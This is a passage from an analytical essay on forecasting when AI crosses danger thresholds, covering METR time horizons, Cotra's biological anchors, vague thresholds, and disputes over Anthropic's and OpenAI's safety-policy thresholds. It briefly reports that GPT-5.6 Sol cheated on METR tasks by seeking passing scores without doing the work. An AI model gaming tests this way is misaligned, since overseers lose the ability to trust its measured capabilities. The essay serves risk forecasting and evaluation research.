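Estimates conflict on how much shorter AI time horizons are for everyday work at AI companies than on benchmarks. Redwood Research estimates a factor of two or three, which would shift a threshold by four to six months. Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. These are 41 and 33 times shorter than benchmark-based estimates and would shift the threshold by 18 or 19 months. Some of this larger gap may come from projections that were too high, because Naam compares company data with projections from the Epoch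 Capabilities Index, whereas Redwood Research compares them with METR's task suite. A forecaster who accepts either figure has to apply it to the threshold or to the present level, because applying it to both would count the gap twice.

### A threshold in training compute

Ajeya Cotra faced the same problem on another scale in 2020, when she worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Her draft report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had trained such a system, so she looked for comparable quantities in biology.

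A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person lives about 10⁹ seconds by age 32, so learning from birth to adulthood takes about 10²⁴ operations. Ajeya Cotra estimated about 10⁴¹ operations for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She gave 65% of her weight to estimates between these two, based on a neural network comparable to the brain. Those estimates varied widely because she did not know whether such a network could learn from feedback that arrives within seconds or would need tasks that last months or years.

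The lifetime and evolution figures are 17 orders of magnitude apart, or about 56 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, growing from one to the other would take 17 years. Cotra expected slower growth. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, so cheaper hardware alone would take more than eight years to provide each factor of ten. Larger budgets and better algorithms would shorten the wait, but budgets could not keep growing at the same rate indefinitely. She estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by about 2031, 50% by about 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 she moved her median to around 2040, partly because she had come to think that less training might be enough.

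Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, criticized the anchors themselves in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were useful as rough bounds, because if even a very wasteful way of training would become affordable by a certain date, people would probably find a better one before then.

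That reply supports the claim that transformative AI will probably arrive before some distant date. It is less useful for preparing for an early crossing, because an upper bound on the required computation does not show how little might be enough. Yudkowsky's objection applies most strongly at the low end, where the lifetime figure is only an analogy.

### Why no experiment can simply find the threshold

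Evaluators can measure how a system performs on a set of tasks, but whether that ability is dangerous also depends on who uses it and the obstacles they face. Suppose an attack takes 1,000 hours of work. A novice would have to give the whole project to the AI. A skilled team might divide it into 50-hour pieces, check each one and combine them, so an AI with a horizon 20 times shorter would be enough. AI would reach the team's threshold almost 16 months before the novice's. The gap is smaller when each step depends heavily on the last, as in the long tasks that METR tries to build.

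Redwood Research's trials suggest that a little human help can improve an AI's performance a lot. The author spent an hour or two writing guidance before the large software projects and reminded the AI of its priorities as it worked. He expects large gains from 15 minutes of advice a day, since the AI often makes mistakes that are obvious to someone who barely follows the project. A system that seems harmless when tested without such help could therefore be dangerous with a competent user, which is one reason companies' safety thresholds often specify whom the AI would be helping.

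The danger level also depends on the user's money and equipment. Redwood Research's horizon estimates assume the AI is allowed to spend about as much as a person would cost for the same work. A government could spend far more and run many attempts at once, while a lone criminal might not be able to afford even one. For a biological weapon, the user would also need a laboratory and materials. An evaluator who tests one budget and one kind of user learns about the threshold only for that combination.

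Defences are the hardest part to reproduce. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. None of the tasks involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few are punishing. A real attacker faces people who respond, and one failed attempt may alert them. Researchers can simulate targets and defenders, but they cannot safely test a dangerous system on real hospitals or power companies to see how they would cope.

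Defenders also improve, so the threshold can move while the forecast is running. Let G be the gap in doublings and D the doubling time of the time horizon, and suppose that better defences double the required horizon every R months. The gap then closes at a rate of 1/D − 1/R doublings a month, and the wait is

m = G / (1/D − 1/R)

If defenders double the threshold once a year, the 15.8-month wait from 8 hours to a work-month grows to 22.5 months. A tenfold uncertainty about today's threshold then adds 17 months to the forecast range instead of 12, because the trend approaches the threshold more slowly. If defenders doubled the threshold every 3.6 months, the trend would never reach it.

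## What if the threshold is vaguely defined, not just unknown?

An engineer who does not know how much weight a bridge can bear faces an unknown threshold. The bridge will fail at a particular load, which calculations or stress tests could reveal. The threshold at which a growing village becomes a town is vague, because the word "town" is not defined by an exact number of inhabitants. Two informed people can read the same complete census and still disagree about when the village became a town, and within some range of populations either answer is reasonable.

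A danger threshold for AI can be unknown, vague or both. The time horizon at which a particular criminal group could shut down a particular hospital is unknown. The point at which AI "substantially helps" attackers is both unknown and vague, because someone has to decide how much help is substantial and which attackers count.

Philosophers disagree about whether vague words lack a sharp boundary. Timothy Williamson's *Vagueness* (1994) argues that some exact number of grains turns a collection into a heap, though nobody can find out which number. Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) treats a vague sentence as true only if it is true under every acceptable way of making it precise. A forecaster doesn't need to choose between these views, because more measurements would not settle borderline cases under either one.

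Fine's approach lends itself to calculation. Let V be the lowest level that any acceptable definition would count as a crossing, and kV the highest. Until the trend reaches V, everyone agrees that AI has not crossed the threshold, and once it passes kV, everyone agrees that it has. With a doubling time D, the time in between is:

crossing period = D × log₂ k

At 3.6 months per doubling, a vague threshold gives the same range of dates as an unknown one, 5.7 months for a threefold band and 12 months for a tenfold band. But unlike an unknown threshold, a vague one has no exact crossing day, so even a historian with every measurement could give only the start and end of the period.

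When a threshold is both unknown and vague, each problem widens the forecast, and the two amounts add together. In the earlier example, the present level is 8 hours and the best guess for the threshold is 167 hours, with a tenfold 90% interval. Suppose the definition is also vague by a factor of three, so that the band around the best guess runs from 96 to 289 hours. The median start of the crossing period is then 12.9 months away and the median end is 18.6 months away. The 90% interval for the start begins at about 7 months and the one for the end finishes at 24.6 months, a total span of 17.7 months. Not knowing the threshold accounts for 12 of those months, and vagueness accounts for the other 5.7. Research on AI and its dangers could shorten the 12 months, but only a decision about what the definition means could remove the 5.7.

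### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy that ties its safeguards to what its AI can do. One threshold in the policy is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
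- AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

AI has to make roughly two years of progress in one. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that by then Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal.

Because this threshold is a speed, a capability index that rises in a straight line never crosses it, however high the index gets. Evaluators also need months of data to measure a speed, so they may discover a crossing long after it happened.

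Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to this threshold among the changes to the policy. Anthropic published the report on 14 August, and it covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic concluded that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but "by less than a factor of 2".

METR then studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and efficiency, staff surveys and internal documents, and interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic turned down a few requests. The Indian Express reports that three of the unreleased models had finished training between July and October.

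METR estimates that the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that interval is treated as a rough probability distribution, the odds that the true figure is above 2 are about even. METR also judged the overall figure to be "around twice", but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Both estimates apply to well-specified tasks, and METR was less sure about broader work.

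METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, its best guess was that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in research. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR used its right to disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

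Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, and several other forecasters shortened their timelines. She works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

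Anthropic's own position changed within days. As it prepared to sell shares to the public, it stated in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two documents that followed: the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2 and a second amendment to the prospectus.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Verdict |
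|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic | not reached by the models of 15 July |
| early November | Anthropic | "may imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR | plausibly crossed by the models of 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra | apparently crossed already |
| 9 November | Anthropic | not met by Claude Mythos 5.2, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic | met, judging by expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

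The dates at issue run from 15 July or earlier to 10 November, a disagreement of almost four months about a threshold that sounds like a simple factor of two.

### How the verdict depends on the definition

Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 when it analysed Anthropic's private numbers, which is "less than a factor of 2". The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Better measurement would help with this part of the dispute, but the rest comes from the wording.

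The policy compares current progress with a baseline, the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. METR's headline estimate uses a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes another comparison from METR, in which Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023. Cotra describes the baseline as the twelve months before October 2025.

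METR warned that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If the fastest sustained stretch was only 10% faster than the average, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.7. But if AI was already speeding up research before October 2025, the baseline is too high and the true ratio is above 1.9.

The estimated speed-up also depends on which models are counted. According to thezvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, adding the latest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. Someone who counts only the company's released models will therefore estimate a lower speed-up than someone who counts everything it has trained.

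Cotra's summary doesn't say how long a rate must last to count as "sustained", which matters because AI companies improve their models in jumps. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. After allowing for that jump, he thinks the test scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted.

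More data could settle much of that disagreement. The AECI's earlier pace was about 15 points a year, so 1.4 times that pace is about 21 points a year and 1.9 times is about 29. After six months without another unusual jump, the two predictions would be almost four points apart. But more data can't settle whether a one-off jump should count towards a "sustained" rate, because that depends on what "sustained" means.

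"Due to AI" can also be read in several ways. METR learned from Anthropic that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and made few contributions fully autonomously. Under a strict reading, this might not count as "automating" research. Someone who does count it still has to decide how much of the doubling AI must cause.

If AI causes 80% of a speed-up to 1.9 times the earlier pace, it adds 0.72 of that pace and other causes add 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing at 1.18 times the earlier pace, so AI makes current progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes the August verdict using this comparison with research done without AI, whereas Cotra compares current progress with past progress.

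Let S be the speed-up over the earlier average pace, with AI still causing 80% of the acceleration. The pace without AI is then 1 + 0.2(S − 1), and S has to reach 2.67 before progress is twice as fast with AI as without it. The other readings need less:

| Reading of the threshold | Speed-up needed over the earlier average |
|---|---|
| Progress is twice as fast as the earlier average | 2.0 |
| Progress is twice as fast as an earlier best stretch that was 10% above the average | 2.2 |
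| AI's contribution alone adds as much as the whole earlier pace | 2.25 |
| Progress is twice as fast as it would be today without AI | 2.67 |

METR's estimate of 1.9 is just below the first figure and well below the last, but its 95% interval includes all four. The top of the band, 2.67, is 1.33 times the bottom, 2.0. Nobody has measured how quickly the speed-up grows. If it doubled every year, it would pass through the band in five months, but if it stayed at 1.9, it would never get there.

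The same readings of the threshold also change the date of a crossing that has already happened. The AECI line steepened in October 2025. If the pace doubled then and the threshold counts a doubling from any cause, Anthropic crossed it a year before METR finished its study. If the threshold requires AI to be the main cause, the crossing came later, because METR thinks other causes contributed a lot at first.

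The verdict also depends on what has to double. Cotra treats progress in capabilities as the product of computing power and better algorithms. Since growth in computing power had not sped up, she estimates that algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if experiments and labour matter equally, the pace of new algorithms grows only with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, Cotra estimates that researchers' work must have sped up four- to ninefold, and perhaps tenfold by now, because ideas get harder to find. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model put their own gain at about twelvefold.

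On the same assumptions, an AI that only doubled the speed of researchers' work would raise the pace of new algorithms by a factor of 1.4 and the overall pace by 21% to 28%. A policy that set its threshold at a doubling of researchers' productivity would therefore have triggered much earlier. Anthropic's staff had reported about a sixfold gain with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before.

On 10 November, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not claim to have observed a doubling with current models. Zinner points out that the determination is compatible with the previous day's system card, which covers a single model. If a company can meet a threshold based on what it expects, the threshold itself includes a forecast, and the date of crossing depends partly on how confident the company has to be.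 The determination does not show that Anthropic accepted Cotra's reading of the evidence.

The redactions make it hard to tell how much of this dispute comes from vagueness and how much from missing information. If everyone had the same data, some of the disagreement would probably disappear. But METR and Anthropic shared much of the private data and still judged the July models differently. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

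### OpenAI's Critical cyber level

Companies sometimes classify a model before they know whether it has crossed a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its then-unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level.

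The two announcements were 25 days apart and concerned the same model. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by 17% in 25 days. The classification therefore probably changed more because of what OpenAI had learned about Astra, or how it decided to treat the remaining doubt, than because of any growth in capability.

The date of a precautionary classification marks when a crossing became too likely for the company to ignore. In the worked case with the tenfold interval, a company that acts on a 10% chance of a crossing would classify its model after 11 months, and one that waits until it is 90% sure would do so after a little over 20. Their announcements would be about nine months apart even if they had identical beliefs about the threshold and watched the same trend.

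If a company announces a crossing when it sees only a small chance that one has happened, the announcement will usually come before the true crossing. It can also come after, because companies classify only the models they test, and an earlier model may have crossed the threshold unnoticed. A forecaster can take the announcement as evidence that the company's tests no longer showed a comfortable margin, but should not treat it as the date of the crossing.

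The time between classifications is a consistent measure of progress only if both classifications use the same standard. OpenAI first treated a model as High, the level below Critical, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, and it did so as a precaution. The time from that date to "cannot rule out" for Critical is six months, or almost seven if counted to the declaration of 1 September.

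### Two dates for general AI

Definitions have an even larger effect on forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which The Indian Express describes as the level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. The forecasting site Metaculus collects forecasts for two versions of AGI. In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900).

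Both questions list tests that a single system must pass. The weaker question includes holding a convincing conversation, doing well on a school mathematics exam and mastering an old video game. The stronger question includes a longer and more hostile conversation test, exam questions from many fields, programming problems, and assembling a complicated model car from its instructions, which takes robotic skill as well as intelligence.

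The medians are 50 months apart. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would be about 14 doublings of the time horizon, or a factor of roughly 15,000. This conversion only gives a sense of scale, because building a model car is a different kind of task from writing software. One person could truthfully report that forecasters expect general AI in 2028 and another that they expect it in 2032, both citing the same website on the same day. Each Metaculus question is fairly precise, but the phrase "general AI" is vague enough to cover both.

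### Whether AGI is a threshold at all

Some critics think AGI is too incoherent a concept to forecast. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI's effects don't suddenly change at any particular level of capability. The effects depend on how people and companies put a system to use, and that process takes much longer than building the system. Businesses and governments would therefore learn little about what to do from an announcement that AGI had arrived. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with nuclear weapons, where one test explosion left no doubt that the capability existed.

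AI's abilities are uneven, which supports treating the crossing as a period. Time horizons for visual computer use are so far behind those for software and research that AGI arrives about two years later if it requires human-level ability at visual computer use as well. Adding more kinds of work would lengthen the crossing period further, and "most tasks" does not specify which tasks to count or how to weight them.

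Forecasters can reply that they do not need the term "AGI". They can predict when a system will reach a precise milestone, such as a 50% time horizon of 167 hours on METR's tasks, and later check whether the date was right. Most of the dangers that safety policies address do not depend on AGI either. For example, a system that cannot assemble a model car could still help attackers break into a power company.

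A precise milestone is a good answer to the charge that such forecasts are meaningless, but it may have little to do with the danger. Metaculus could still be waiting for a system that masters one particular video game long after AI had become dangerous in every way that matters. Forecasters who avoid such arbitrary tests often bring vagueness back. For example, companies will rarely have to choose between the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder and their human software engineers, so somebody has to judge which they would choose.

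Replacing a vague threshold with a precise milestone turns part of the problem into ignorance about how that milestone relates to the danger. This is usually an improvement, because evidence can reduce ignorance. But extra detail does not always make a definition precise. In August, thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had replaced simple statements of its thresholds with more specific ones. In November, its threshold for AI research still allowed at least four readings of "twice as fast".

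## How well are the present level and the pace of progress known?

An error in the present level shifts the crossing date as much as an error of the same factor in the threshold, but in the opposite direction. If the leading system's time horizon is twice the measured value, the crossing comes one doubling time earlier than forecast. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait by the same proportion.

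### The range for the present level

METR gives a 95% interval with each time horizon. It draws random samples of its tasks and of the AI's attempts, recalculates the horizon for each sample, and measures how much the results vary. METR says these intervals have historically extended about a factor of two in each direction. That is a fourfold range, or two doublings, which takes 7.2 months to cross if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The intervals for the best recent models are wider.

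| Model | Range for the 50% horizon | Doublings | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, old suite | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 to 66 hours | 3.7 | 13.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8.5 to 55 hours | 2.7 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 to over 270 hours | over 4.5 | over 16 |

The ranges widened because the suite had too few tasks that were hard enough for the newest models. To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the data put only a weak upper limit on its horizon. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artefact.

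GPT-5.6 Sol's range has a different cause. Its horizon depends on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated by trying to get a passing score without doing the task as intended. Adding more tasks would not settle this, because someone has to decide what counts as a success. That decision may also depend on which danger is being forecast. Finding a way around a test does not show that a model can do the work, but it may show a skill that matters for hacking.

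Uncertainty about the present level widens the forecast by less than the last column suggests, as long as the error in that level is independent of the error in the threshold. Independent errors often partly offset each other, so their standard deviations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If Mythos Preview's interval describes a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is 0.69 doublings. The tenfold threshold interval has a standard deviation of 1.01 doublings. The combined standard deviation is √(0.69² + 1.01²) = 1.22 doublings, which widens the 90% interval for the crossing from 12 months to 14.5.

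Harder tasks can narrow these ranges. In January, METR (2026) got much tighter intervals for recent models by enlarging its task suite. The longer tasks in the update of 20 November 2026 should also help, but Kinniment and colleagues still describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their report.

The update also raised the estimate of the present level. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that the horizon still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour horizon is 2.3 doublings above the 8 hours used in the earlier examples, so the median wait for a threshold of one work-month falls from 15.8 months to 7.4. A tenfold interval around that threshold puts the crossing between 1.4 and 13.4 months away.

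Even a perfect measurement would be slightly out of date. METR tracks public models, sometimes measures them well after their release, and skips some. If a company's unreleased models are three months ahead of its public ones, a forecast based on public models will date a danger that begins inside the company three months too late.

### Errors in the human times and in the fitted curve

METR's interval covers the uncertainty from which tasks happen to be in the suite, which METR considers the largest source, but not the uncertainty from METR's choices in analysing the results. In March 2026 METR tried alternatives to several of those choices, and the table shows the effect on the 50% horizons of recent models or of Opus 4.6 alone.

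| Change to the analysis | Fall in the 50% horizon | Delay to the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Another reasonable success curve, recent models | up to 35% | up to 2.2 months |
| Private tasks only, Opus 4.6 | 40% | 2.7 months |
| No task longer than 8 hours, recent models | 10–15% | 0.5–0.8 months |
| Correction for noisy human times, leading models | about 30%, possibly 0–60% | 1.9 months, possibly 0–4.8 |

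The shape of the curve matters because models sometimes fail very easy tasks. METR's S-shaped curve can fit those failures only by flattening, which lengthens the model's horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. When METR changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

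Leaving out the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to about 7 hours, mainly because the model did very well on the five public problems from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

METR trusts the human task times less than any other part of its horizon estimates. It estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose lengths were overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models.

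These changes mostly lower 50% horizons, so a forecaster who relies on METR's central estimates will probably put the crossing somewhat too early. Estimates of 80% horizons tend to be too low instead. METR found that reasonable alternative curves could double them, which would move the crossing of a threshold that requires 80% reliability 3.6 months earlier.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November 2026 barely changed the doubling time, but it found that uncertainty about how long tasks take humans could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, so the crossing could come 4.3 months earlier or later.

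The doubling time is much steadier than the level because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor, called a level shift, raises or lowers the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Random errors in individual tasks mostly average out. An error that grows with task length tilts the line only a little, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000.

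Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, pointed out an exception. The human completion times for most of the longer tasks are estimates, so a systematic error in them would affect the results for recent models but not early ones. Suppose the horizon appears to double every 3.6 months for two years, or 6.7 times in total, but METR has overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two. The horizon has then actually doubled 5.7 times, or once every 4.2 months. A statistician who works with METR wrote that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had finished them, so this kind of error is a serious possibility in any claim about recent acceleration.

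### When a level shift cancels out

A level shift does no harm if the threshold contains the same error as the present level. Suppose the measured present level is a times its true value and the estimated threshold is b times its true value. With a doubling time D, the forecast wait is wrong by

error = D × log₂(b/a)

If a and b are equal, the error is zero however large they are.

For example, suppose METR's task times, which come from newcomers, are five times as long as those of people who know the project. If an evaluator sets the threshold by timing newcomers on a dangerous project, the threshold is also five times too long, and the two errors cancel. But if the evaluator asks an experienced hacker how long the project takes, only the present level is overstated. It then looks 2.3 doublings closer to the threshold than it is, and the forecast comes out 8.4 months too early.

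The error also cancels when experts define the threshold by comparison with an existing system. If they judge that a danger begins at four times a particular model's horizon, the threshold is two doublings above that model, even if the estimates in hours are wrong. METR adds that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than individual horizons, because different models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks.

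*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), a statistical reanalysis by an independent blogger, shows the effect of changing only the estimate of the present level. It distinguishes two meanings of an 80% horizon. The first is the task length at which a model completes a task of average difficulty 80% of the time. The second is the length at which it completes a randomly chosen task 80% of the time, which is shorter because hard tasks lower the success rate more than easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first was 21.1 minutes and the second 0.8 minutes.

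If growth is exponential, switching from one meaning to the other delays a one-month horizon by 20 months in the blogger's own table, from February 2029 to October 2030. The blogger nevertheless wrote that the switch changes timelines by no more than about a year, because it is only a level shift. The 20-month delay matches the formula, since the present level falls by a factor of 26, or 4.7 doublings, and the post estimates 4.3 months per doubling. The threshold stayed at one month, so it did not offset the fall in the present level.

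A METR researcher replied that METR's method is closer to the second meaning and that it had given 42 minutes for a later model, compared with the blogger's two figures of about 110 minutes and 5 minutes. The blogger withdrew the claim that METR measures the first meaning, but doubted that it measures the second either. The level of an 80% horizon is therefore much less certain than that of a 50% horizon, for which the two meanings give exactly the same figure.

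### When equal multiples are not equal steps

A level shift moves every point on the scale by the same distance. Nguyen and Fithian, however, find that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that some stretches of the scale are easier to cross than others. This kind of error does not cancel, because it affects the distance between the present level and the threshold.

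The flat stretch covers 3.9 doublings, which the formula converts into 14 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If a similar stretch lay between today's horizon and a danger threshold, the crossing could happen as much as 14 months earlier than the formula predicts. A stretch in which difficulty rises unusually fast would delay the crossing.

Nguyen and Fithian consider both kinds of stretch possible among longer tasks, and the usual method would not reveal either of them.

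They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also scored each AI's ability directly from its successes and failures, without expressing it as a length of time. After rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. This suggests that the steady trend reflects a real improvement in ability on these tasks, even if a tenfold increase in task length does not always mean the same amount of progress.

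### The doubling time and the choice of window

METR's January estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. From a present level of 8 hours, the trend reaches a work-month in 15.4 months at the fast end of that interval and 23.2 months at the slow end, a difference of almost 8 months. For a work-year, the difference is 14 months because nearly twice as many doublings remain. The effect of uncertainty about the pace on the forecast therefore shrinks as the gap closes, while the effect of uncertainty about the present level does not.

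The independent reanalysis estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months (about 113 to 155 days). Its author considers the interval too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact. Still, two quite different methods gave nearly the same doubling time for recent models.

Neither interval includes the doubling times that METR gets from other parts of its data, which are 89 days since 2024 and 196 days since 2019. The intervals measure how precisely the data determine the slope within one window, but they don't show which window best predicts the future. A forecaster who adopts the interval of 107 to 161 days is therefore assuming that 2023 is the right starting point.

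Choosing a window requires explaining why progress sped up. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post, puts growth at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months). It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with a score) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. A company can multiply its spending on a new method many times over while that spending is small, but once the method takes up a large share of the budget, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the budget.

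Suppose the horizon starts at 8 hours and doubles every 3.6 months for a year, then every 7.6 months. It reaches a work-month after 20 months, compared with 16 if the faster pace had continued, and a work-year after 47 months, compared with 29. A slowdown causes little delay if the horizon is already close to the threshold when the slowdown begins.

METR's measurements had not shown the slowdown by November 2026, if the 3.6-month figure that Faisal cites is right. METR's study of Anthropic found that the company's own index had sped up. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, Infobae reports, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about such obstacles several times during the study. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain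 much of Anthropic's acceleration. If they are right, the pace depends on whether investors keep paying for that growth.

The doubling time also depends on the definition of the horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* (2026) defines it as the length of the longest tasks on which an AI is still more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

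The new measure can move so fast because it is the point where two falling curves cross, one for the AI and one for people. When the curves have similar slopes, a small rise in the AI's curve moves the crossing point a long way. The post estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that AI will match human reliability at every task length in roughly 2026 or 2027. The faster doubling time applies only to a threshold stated on the new scale, such as a danger that begins when AI becomes more reliable than people at month-long work, so it is not a correction to METR's.

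### Whether the line will stay straight

All these doubling times assume that progress continues along a straight line on the logarithmic chart. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compared that line with three curves. In the quadratic model growth keeps accelerating, in the power-law model it may speed up or slow down, and in the saturating model ability levels off. All four fitted METR's newer data about equally well but gave very different forecast dates.

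| Shape | Mean date for a one-month horizon | Mean date for a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic curve give dates 10 months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon, which the AI Futures Project has associated with automated coding. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The data barely changed the range of dates assumed at the start, so they provide almost no evidence about whether there is such a date or when it would be.

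A METR researcher objected that the accelerating curves would probably fit the older AI models badly, going back to GPT-2 in 2019. The author refitted the statistical models to the full data and found much the same result, though no smooth curve fit the change of pace around 2024 well.

Forecasters therefore have to rely on assumptions. The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. According to METR, changing this parameter alone can move the forecast date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on its value.

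A simple version shows why it has so much influence. Let the first doubling take D months and let each later one take r times as long as the one before. The wait for n doublings is

m = D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last if r = 0.9, and 10% more if r = 1.1. The table starts from 8 hours and a first doubling of 3.6 months. Its last row is the 50% horizon of about 100,000 hours that corresponds to Lifland's median in 2025.

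| Threshold | Doublings | 10% quicker each time | Constant | 10% slower each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 4.4 | 13 months | 16 months | 19 months |
| Work-year | 8.0 | 21 months | 29 months | 41 months |
| 100,000 hours | 13.6 | 27 months | 49 months | 96 months |

The assumed shape of the trend changes the forecast date by a few months if the threshold is a work-month, but if the threshold is 100,000 hours, the forecast can be either a little over two years or eight years, depending on the shape.

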